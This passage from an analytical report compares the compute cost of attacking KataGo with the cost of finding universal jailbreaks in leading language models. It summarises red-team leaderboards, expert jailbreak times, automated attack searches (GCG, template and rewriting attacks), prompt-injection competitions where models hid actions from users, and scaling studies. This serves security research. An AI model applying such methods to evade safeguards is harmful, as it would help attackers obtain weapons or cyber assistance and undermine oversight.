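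The new training shows no such rise. Training took 1,155 GPU-days to reach a 47% win rate against the May 2023 engine, 1,098 to reach 65% against the December engine, and 293 to reach 75% against the May 2024 engine, which had had the most adversarial training of the three. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the December engine was harder to exploit than the May 2024 one. They guess that the continuous adversary trained against too long a series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. Each attack was trained only once, so luck could account for much of the difference.

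The win rates are better evidence that hardening helped. No attack has regained a 97% win rate at 4,096 visits against a hardened KataGo, and the cost of doing so is unknown.

The 26% for the ninth adversary counts some of the same compute on both sides of the ratio. The hardened engine's 28,296 GPU-days and the ninth adversary's 7,337 both include the 6,332 spent on the original adversary and its first eight successors. Someone who already had the eighth adversary would need only the last 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6% of the engine's total. Someone without it could rerun all nine rounds with roughly 7,600 GPU-days. There may be a method that takes less compute and works at high search, but neither of the two outside attacks does both.

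The transformer's ratio is 467%, or 73% without the original adversary's compute. Both figures assume a well-configured training run, but the researchers ran the transformer with more numerical precision than it needed, which slowed it down. They actually spent 1,247 GPU-days on the engine and 711 on retraining the adversary, which gives a ratio of 57%, or 235% with the original adversary included. The ratio for the same attack on the same engine therefore ranges from 57% to 467%, depending on whether we include the original adversary and whether we assume a well-configured run.

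Whichever figure we choose, the ratio is high because the transformer took relatively little compute to build. KataGo's 2022 network took nearly 39 times as much, yet the total compute used to beat each was about the same. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the ratio of a tenth found for KataGo holds for other systems.

### What more search buys the engine

An engine's owner can also respond to an attack by letting the engine search more. The December 2023 engine needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, so 65,536 visits is about a thousand times the search it needs against people.

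More search works very well against some of the attacks. The gift attack quickly loses effectiveness above 1,024 visits, and going from 512 visits to 4,096 nearly eliminated the atari and stalling attacks. It works less well against the others. Increasing search sixteenfold, from 4,096 visits to 65,536, reduced the continuous adversary's win rate from 65% to 27%, the big-ring adversary's from 75% to 56%, and the ninth adversary's from 59% to 42%. At 42%, an attacker needs two or three attempts on average to win a game. The owner has to run the extra search on every move of every game, including games against honest opponents.

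Tseng and colleagues compare this with how much extra search the engine needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The engine needs more extra search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat that copy, although those adversaries lose to amateurs.

Extra search also increases the compute needed to train an attack. For the atari adversary, getting from 256 visits to 1,024 took slightly more than four times the compute, so compute grew about as fast as the search. Even if that trend continued, an owner might not be able to keep attackers out by searching more, because the continuous, big-ring and ninth adversaries never trained against more than 1,024 visits and still won many games at 65,536.

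Researchers can't yet tell in advance which attacks will still work at high visits. The big-ring and stalling adversaries both started from a late version of the ring attack and followed similar training schedules, but only the big-ring one carried over. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. The atari adversary had stopped improving when its training ended. With more training, it might have stayed at 4% or made a similar jump.

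### Finding attacks costs more than fixing them

Over the nine rounds, training the engine took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. The true gap was slightly larger, because the official count includes only 238 GPU-days for the first adversary, which actually took 703 because of a poor setting.

Fixing a known flaw takes little compute because the adversary exploits it in game after game. In the first round, the engine's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days. The adversary, by contrast, has to find a position that the engine still misjudges, and most of what it tries will fail.

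This is good news for a developer who faces an attack that never changes. Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go engine on a large enough collection of attacks may even secure it fully. But the developer has to find those attacks first, while an attacker needs to find only one that the developer missed. On average, each round took 568 GPU-days to find an attack and 31 to fix it. If 100 more variations remained, finding them all at that rate would take about 57,000 GPU-days, over twice the compute used to train KataGo's 2022 network, and fixing them would take about 3,100.

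Finding attacks with less compute would therefore help the defence, and Tseng and colleagues propose this as one option. In latent adversarial training, for example, the attacker changes the numbers inside the network directly, without having to find a sequence of moves that would produce them. If that cut the compute needed to find attacks to a tenth, the 57,000 GPU-days would fall to 5,700.

They also suggest replacing plain self-play. One alternative, PSRO, trains a growing population of strategies against each other. Another, DeepNash, approximates a strategy that no opponent can exploit and has learned the board game Stratego. Either might come across ring attacks during training and learn to avoid them.

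The last proposal from Tseng and colleagues is an engine that keeps learning while someone is trying to exploit it. All the attacks so far trained against a frozen copy, and an engine that kept changing would presumably be harder to exploit. This could protect an engine that people can only reach through a server, but it would do little for KataGo, because anyone can download it and practise on a frozen copy. Tseng and colleagues did not test any of their proposals.

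### KataGo since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a newly trained attack on any KataGo network later than the one from May 2024. The project's release notes from April 2025 to May 2026, ending with KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), mention experimental support for training transformers but no test against ring attacks. KataGo has since released transformer networks. In *Transformers are here*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reported that they gave stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often, but it did not mention rings specifically. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as one of the areas where Go programs still struggle.

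The closest thing to a newer test used a different engine. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on a million games between strong human players. Using 24 recorded games by the original ring adversary, the paper estimates that the attack would succeed 24% of the time against this network and 70% against a purely convolutional one with the same number of blocks. The improvement is large, but nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network. Wu's update had reduced the continuous adversary's win rate against KataGo even further, from 65% to 3%, but only 293 GPU-days of new training then produced an adversary that won 75% of its games.

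## What does it cost to find a jailbreak in a leading language model?

KataGo's developer spent little on defence, and the attackers had to beat the engine at the game it was trained to win. Companies that sell language models have put years of work into safeguards to keep the models from helping people build weapons or break into computers. They train the model to refuse such requests. Some also run classifiers, separate models that check what users ask and what the model answers.

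Someone planning an attack will have many questions, so a single forbidden answer is of limited use to them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information. Finding one takes more work than getting a single forbidden answer, so a quoted price is hard to interpret unless it specifies which of the two it covers.

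### How FAR.AI arrives at a dollar figure

The most detailed prices come from FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public papers, code and forums. These combine in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems with the owner's consent) built another 500 by hand.

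Timm and colleagues tested each model on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate jailbreak first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. They tried the candidates that passed both stages on all 72. They call a candidate a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

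The random candidates included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, but none for Claude or GPT. Each jailbreak found cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so the whole search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

Those averages are useful to someone buying many jailbreaks, but an attacker may need only one. To estimate the cost of a single jailbreak, Timm and colleagues use the longer formula described earlier, which multiplies the price per query by the number of queries per candidate and the number of candidates per success, then corrects for duplicates.

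The full test takes 103 queries because that is the smallest sample that reliably distinguishes a method that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If a share s of candidates passes the short test of 8 queries, the average is 8 + 95s queries per candidate. Suppose, for illustration, that a query costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the short test and one in 50 is universal. Each candidate then takes an average of 17.5 queries, or about 88 cents, and a success costs about $44. If the successes overlap enough to require a correction factor of 3, the estimate rises to about $131.

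With the real data, finding the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Neither model yielded one in biology. An attacker who skips the short test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

The two methods can give different results for where a model is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, the lowest of any domain for that model. The longer formula puts it at $206, the highest of the four domains where Grok failed. Many of the cyber jailbreaks were presumably near-copies of each other or barely cleared the 75% bar, and the formula gives less credit for both. The announcement also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but no jailbreak in the tests was universal for Grok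 4.5 in biology.

### Better guesses and imperfect grading

Of the expert red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) were for Gemini, compared with about 6% and 2% of the random candidates. The expert's success rate was 12 times the random rate against Grok and 26 times against Gemini, but the dollar figures leave out the expert's time.

The expert's candidates mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the other pool, but with higher success rates. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the two pools' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Neither pool produced a jailbreak against Claude or GPT.

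Automated graders decided which answers counted as successes. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, they marked 2% of failures as successes and missed 24% of real successes. If the misses fell evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, barely above the 75% bar. In biology, where the graders missed a third of successes, it would score 67% and fail. This might partly explain why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini yielded a universal jailbreak in biology. But the misses can't be quite even, because the expert's candidates included ten in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

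The true prices for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably lower than the published ones. Grading errors are less likely to have hidden many successes against Claude and GPT, because people who checked 200 responses from earlier models in those two families found no successful jailbreaks. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks may be less useful than they look.

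### How strong is the lower bound?

The only figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is the lower bound of $14,200, calculated with the rule of three. This bound looks too high for the attacker it describes. The same figure appears for Grok in biology, but the entire random search against Grok cost about $3,700 across all five domains. The rule of three gives a bound of about a third of the cost of a failed search, so the biology figure should be at most about $1,200. Adding the expert's 500 candidates would not account for the difference.

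The bound is also the same whether or not the attacker uses the short test, although an attacker who drops each failing candidate after 8 queries spends about a thirteenth as much as one who runs all 103. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who runs all 103, the formula gives about $1,100 for the one who uses the short test.

Claude and GPT still did much better than Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI describes the difference in price as more than a hundredfold, but the tests may show only about a tenfold difference from Grok and a smaller one from Gemini. The true difference could be far larger, because a failed search sets no upper limit on the cost.

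The test was also fairly easy. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that it was deliberately not the hardest possible. It left out searches that adjust to a model's responses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concludes that even these models can still be reliably broken by sustained automated attacks.

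### What experts can do in a few hours

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute measure the effort of finding a jailbreak in hours of expert work. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that by December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to get answers to biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to more than $1,400.

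This fortyfold rise partly reflects the difference between reusing a known flaw and discovering a new one. In the 10 minutes, the expert found and applied a flaw in the earlier model that was already public, so that time excludes the work of discovering it. The 7 hours went into developing a new jailbreak. The figures therefore show that the later developer had blocked the known methods, but not how much harder it had become to invent a new one.

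Not every developer blocks known jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone who could send the model a prompt could use the jailbreak. The UK institute attributes such differences between developers mostly to how much effort each puts into its defences, and much less to how capable its model is.

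In 2026, the institute's jailbreaks still took hours to develop. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

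The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better in testing before its release. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned about, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak in either. The fixes may have helped, but the tests also differed. FAR.AI recombined mostly public methods, which companies with good safeguards have had time to defend against, whereas the institute's experts can invent new ones. Six hours of expert work at $200 an hour costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. That figure excludes the years of practice the experts needed to work that fast, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

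A jailbreak can cost the developer much more than it costs to find. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using it, because of a jailbreak that unlocked its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. FAR.AI began testing Fable 5 about two weeks later, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak.

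### Automated searches for a few hundred dollars

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that adapts to its target, a kind of search that FAR.AI left out. The researchers believe it was the first fully automated method to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute put the cost of the search at about $330 for Anthropic's classifiers and $210 for the classifier that checks what users send to GPT-5.

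The jailbreak against Anthropic's system raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from zero to 25.5%, and simple additional prompting raised it to 68%. Against GPT-5's classifier, the average score was 76%. The 68% and 76% scores are close to FAR.AI's 75% bar, although the two groups scored answers differently.

Timm and colleagues left such searches out partly because they considered them much more expensive. In dollars, these two cost about as much as the random search needed for Gemini, but they took 660,000 and 800,000 queries, many of which set off the classifier. Davies and colleagues point out that a developer could watch for that pattern across many requests even if no single request gives the attacker away. The $330 leaves out the new accounts an attacker would have to buy if theirs kept getting banned, as well as the work of inventing the search method.

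Around $100 can buy much weaker attacks. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had an AI coding agent repeatedly rewrite a program that attacks language models and keep the changes that improved its score. Two complete runs took about 15.4 hours and cost $115.85. The run against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini cost $74.78 of that total and produced 258 successful prompts, or 29 cents each.

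The researchers made a fixed set of 200 prompts from that run. These prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 26.8% against o4-mini, well short of what FAR.AI counts as universal. When the researchers repeated the ones that had worked, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. Still, an attacker who is content with occasional success can run the set against another model for only $1 to $3.

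A jailbreak found for 29 cents is clearly not equivalent to one found for $278. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a way to grade jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the grades would reflect how much ability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Discovery costs would be easier to compare if researchers published a grade with each cost.

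For the newest models, there are attack success rates but no comparable prices for finding a jailbreak. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a single attempt getting past chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% (about one in 71) for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% (about one in 18) for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are for individual requests, not for finding a universal jailbreak.

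Grok seems to have become harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom of the August ranking in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), by the security company F5. A later ranking, in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 third. F5 tests common attacks, so its rankings measure resistance to known methods more than to new ones. Still, the $58 price for breaking Grok may already be out of date.

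### What developers have paid outsiders

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version of its classifiers. The outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. If each hour counts as one attempt, the rule of three suggests that such a group would need more than 1,000 hours on average to find one.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version for about a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour of work. Later that year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent's biology safeguards.

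These awards are a poor guide to the cost of finding a jailbreak. Most participants earned nothing, and some probably took part for fun or reputation. Even at $20 an hour, their time in the public challenge was worth $74,000, more than Anthropic paid out. A professional might have needed far fewer hours; the UK institute's experts needed about seven for one of the better-defended models of the time. A year later, the automated search got through Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries.

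### The price as a share of the model's cost

Developers rarely publish what a model costs to train. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. The leading models of 2026 probably cost roughly $100 million to $1 billion, so the table uses both figures. The wages of $200 an hour for experts and $20 for participants in the challenge are assumptions.

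| What the search found | Discovery cost | Share of $100 million | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak, Grok 4.5 (average) | $58 | 0.00006% | 0.000006% |
| Universal jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro (average) | $278 | 0.0003% | 0.00003% |
| Automated search, Anthropic's classifiers | $330 | 0.0003% | 0.00003% |
| Six expert hours, GPT-5.5 | $1,200 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| None found, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (published bound) | over $14,200 | over 0.01% | over 0.001% |
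| Public challenge, Anthropic's classifiers | $74,000 | 0.07% | 0.007% |

The attack on KataGo used about 10% as much compute as training the engine. Every successful search in the table cost less than 0.1% as much as the model it broke, and most cost far less. These figures leave out the cost of developing the attackers' tools, but the share would still be small if it were included. If FAR.AI had spent $1 million on its toolkit and all of it were counted toward one jailbreak, that would be 1% of the cost of a $100 million model or 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion one. FAR.AI can also reuse the toolkit on every new model.

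None of the four companies seems to have published what its safeguards alone cost. The cost of finding an exploit in KataGo reached a tenth of the cost of training it. For finding a jailbreak to cost a tenth as much as the safeguards, Grok's safeguards would have to have cost $580 and Gemini's $2,780. At the same ratio, the published bound for Claude and GPT would correspond to safeguards that cost $142,000, which is less than a small team of engineers costs for a year.

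Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of Claude's and GPT's safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. That work must have cost millions of dollars, so finding a jailbreak is also cheap relative to building the safeguards, unless finding one in those two models costs far more than the bound.

Safeguards also cost the developer money every time someone uses the model, even for harmless requests. The updated classifiers that Anthropic described in early 2025 added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, though later versions need much less. An attacker can pay for a search once and reuse the result until someone fixes the flaw.

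### Getting past a safeguard is not the same as beating the model

Most of the cost of a language model goes into making it good at writing, reasoning and programming. Refusing harmful requests is a small additional task, and an attacker needs to change only the outcome of that task. KataGo's adversary, by contrast, had to win at Go, the task to which KataGo devotes its whole network and search. These ratios therefore don't show that a few hundred dollars can defeat a system that cost a billion.

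An attacker also wants the jailbroken model to keep its other abilities. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied several jailbreaks to three of Anthropic's models. The automated search from Davies and colleagues got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. This is like a Go player getting KataGo to choose their moves. It makes a jailbreak valuable to a criminal, but it doesn't show whether a weaker system could outplay the model.

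Refusing dangerous questions is hard because many of them closely resemble ones that a chemist or a network administrator asks at work, and a developer loses customers if the safeguards block the legitimate questions. This difficulty has little to do with the model's strength. The UK institute suggests that misuse with fewer harmless counterparts may be easier to defend against. There is no such trade-off with KataGo, because defending its stones properly doesn't block any legitimate use.

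Attackers can also choose their target and try again after a failure. Someone who can't break Claude can turn to Grok, or download a model with public weights and cheaply remove its safeguards. In a real contest with a capable AI system, there may be only one system to beat, and a failed attempt could give the attacker away. The closest equivalent to the Go experiments would be a weak system trained to beat a leading language model at something the model is trying to win, such as a negotiation or a hacking competition. The price of a jailbreak is very weak evidence of what it would cost to train such a system.

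## Do larger or more capable models cost more to attack?

FAR.AI's prices can't show whether a more capable model is harder to attack, because the four companies also differ in how much work they put into safeguards. A better test is to attack models that differ in size and little else. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) does this with two families of open models. The Pythia models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and have between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters.

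### Size without safety training

In six of the seven tasks, the model chose between two answers. It judged whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, or which of two words was longer. In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests.

The attacks added meaningless text to the prompt, usually at the end. The strongest attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), started with ten arbitrary tokens and improved them one at a time, using the model's weights to choose which replacements to try. An attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one, or a refusal into a harmful reply.

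Howe and colleagues measured attack compute as a share of the compute used for pretraining, the main stage of training on general text. Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and processing T tokens with it takes about 2NT. N cancels when the second is divided by the first, so the share for any Pythia model is T divided by 900 billion. A millionth of the pretraining compute is therefore enough to process about 900,000 tokens, whatever the model's size. For the largest Pythia model, that would take under a minute on a chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second.

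A millionth is a much smaller fraction than the tenth of KataGo's training compute that the ring attack used. But it covers an attack on only one email, and the attacker has to start again for the next one.

By this measure, size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attack somewhat better on reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

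The trend was clearest on the refusal task, where every increase in size made the model more resistant. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training the chat models had already received, since larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

Extra attack compute helped much more predictably than extra size. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew roughly as a power of the compute spent:

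odds of success = c × (attack compute)^a

If a is 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles the odds of success, which roughly doubles the success rate when that rate is low. Larger models usually had a smaller a, so each extra unit of compute helped the attacker less.

### A little adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

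Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of pretraining compute to alter one email succeeded half the time against Pythia models classifying spam. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. That training took ten times as much compute as attacking one email, so an attacker who targets more than ten emails uses more compute than the defender did.

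Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance but more total compute, because each round used more. Any advantage they had at the start persisted but did not grow.

### When both sides double their compute

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. The relationship is roughly a power law:

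attack compute = k × (defence compute)^s

The exponent s is the slope of the line on a chart with logarithmic axes. If s were 1, an attacker would have to double their compute to keep the same success rate whenever the defender doubled theirs. It was below 1 for every model size studied, so the attacker's success rate rises when both sides double their compute.

Suppose s is 0.5, the defender has spent $1,000, and a 2% success rate costs the attacker $1 per email. If the defender doubles its spending to $2,000, the attacker needs to spend $1.41 per email to keep the same success rate. To make the attack ten times as expensive, the defender would have to spend a hundred times as much, or $100,000.

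The slope describes how the two costs grow, but not which side pays more in total. In the example, the defender paid an extra $1,000 once, while the attacker pays an extra 41 cents for every email. After about 2,400 emails, the attacker's extra spending exceeds the defender's. At a 2% success rate, one email in 50 gets through, so a criminal who needs only one success would stop long before that.

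Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, so an attacker needed more compute for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the shift continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it, even if the slope of each model's curve stays below 1.

This extrapolation assumes that a trend seen up to about 12 billion parameters holds for models many times larger, and that developers keep increasing adversarial training as their models grow. The increase in training looks feasible, because in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which used a similar training method, the defence needed a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grew.

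A more doubtful assumption is that attackers will keep using attacks like the ones in training. The models had trained against text added at the end of the prompt. When Howe and colleagues inserted the text slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted text placed at the start. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack was new. Training KataGo against one kind of ring also did little to protect it against the next.

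Finally, the extrapolation is based on models that sort text into two categories. A chatbot has to refuse harmful requests however the user phrases them, and there are many more ways to attack it. The experiment also left out some of the defender's options, such as classifiers that screen the model's inputs or outputs and more efficient ways of finding attacks to train on.

### Cheap attacks stay cheap

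GCG requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computation. Most people who jailbreak a chatbot use simpler methods, and model size matters less for these. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared how much computation GCG and two other attacks needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests. In one, another language model keeps rewriting the request. The other picks from eight ready-made templates, such as telling the model to play a character without rules.

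The table gives the results for three Qwen2.5 chat models, in trillions of operations. The last column shows how often each attack succeeded within ten steps against the smallest and largest models.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase | Success rate, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% to 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99% to 97% |
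| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% to 94% |

Much of the 20-fold increase for GCG comes from the target model being about 15 times as large. Most of GCG's computing goes into running the target, so the attack would have needed about 15 times as much computing even if the larger model had been no harder to fool.

The larger models also took more compute to build. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion each, so the 7-billion-parameter model took about eight times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Relative to pretraining compute, the compute needed for GCG therefore rose about 2.4-fold between those two models, while the compute needed for the template attack fell to about a third. Since an attacker can choose the method that needs the least compute, the ratio of attack compute to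 pretraining compute fell as these models grew.

That estimate is rough because the totals include a judge, a separate model that checks whether each answer is harmful. The judge's compute per answer doesn't depend on the size of the target, so including it hides part of the increase for the template attack. How much it hides is unclear, because the input lengths in the paper imply that the judge uses about 32 trillion operations per verdict, which is more than the reported total for the whole template attack.

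Training changed the computation needed for an attack more than size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked Tulu 3, an open model, after each stage of its training, with its size fixed at 8 billion parameters. The template attack took 9.2 trillion operations against the version with only pretraining and 52.4 trillion, nearly six times as many, after the next stage, in which the model learned from examples of good answers. Two later stages, which trained it on preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) and on tasks with checkable answers, reduced the number to 25.7 trillion.

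Safety training can also make a model harder to break with one attack and easier to break with another. A version of Qwen3 with extra safety training took 24.5 trillion computing operations to break with templates, slightly more than the original's 21.2 trillion. But GCG, which never reached a 50% success rate against the original, reached it against the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations.

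The amount of computing the template attack needed against the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between types of harm. Harassment requests took the most and computer crime requests the least. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect the training data is the reason, because developers' collections of harmful examples cover some subjects more than three times as heavily as others. A single estimate for a model can therefore be several times too high for the subject an attacker cares about.

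### Preparing an attack on a smaller model

An attacker can spend less on attacking a large model by searching for the attack on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to prepare text on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, then tried it on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. It worked on 15% of requests. Success levelled off after the first few steps, so more computing helped little. The method doesn't need the larger model's weights, so it can be used against models that companies keep private.

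Both of those models come from the same company, and attacks may carry over less well to a rival's model with stronger safeguards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models using prompt injection. This means planting text in material that a model reads, such as an email or web page, to make it follow an outsider's instructions. An attack counted only if the model also hid what it had done from the user.

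The researchers later tried the successful attacks on the other models. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks in the test set that had succeeded against Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Searching on a weak model therefore saves little if the real target is among the best defended, but an exploit found in a well-defended model is likely to work on many others. The cost of finding it should then be divided among all the models it breaks, as with the ring attack in Go.

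### The gap between attacker and target

The attacker's ability also affects the cost. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, with 29 models as targets. They first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse the task. Each attacker used methods that imitate human ones, such as rewording a refused request or leading up to it over several messages. It had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

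Ability here means the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. Attackers' success rose roughly linearly with their scores. Scores in psychology and other social sciences predicted success better than scores in the natural sciences did, perhaps because jailbreaking resembles persuasion. Success fell gradually as the target's score approached the attacker's, then quickly once the target's score was higher.

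To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues converted scores and success rates with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. The typical target followed this curve:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable (a gap of zero), the attacker succeeds on 31% of requests. The forecast for human attackers assumes a score of 0.898. The table applies the paper's curve to targets of increasing ability. Its last column converts the success rate over 25 attempts into the average number of attempts per success, assuming for simplicity that attempts are independent and all requests are equally hard.

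| Target's score | Gap | Predicted human success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.69 | 89% | 12 |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 49% | 37 |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 67 |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 221 |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% | about 3,600 |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. Measured in the attacker's time, the forecast is less dramatic than the fall from 31% to 0.7% suggests. At one minute per attempt, 3,600 attempts take 60 hours, which a determined attacker could manage.

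The far end of the curve is also the least certain. For gaps below −3.5, it predicts a success rate of about 0.1%, but the researchers report only that the observed rates were below 20%. The forecast also excludes four early Llama models from Meta, which resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Later Llama models no longer had this extra resistance. At least one of the four had apparently received adversarial training, and others were known for refusing even harmless requests.

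An AI attacker can improve, unlike the human attacker in the forecast, whose ability is held fixed. By the same curve, an attacker that scores 0.62 succeeds on 5% of requests against a target that scores 0.85. An attacker that also scores 0.85 succeeds on 31%, so it needs about a seventh as many attempts per success. The cost of attacking a model already in use may therefore fall each time someone releases a stronger open model, unless the developer improves the model's safeguards.

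### What human attackers still manage

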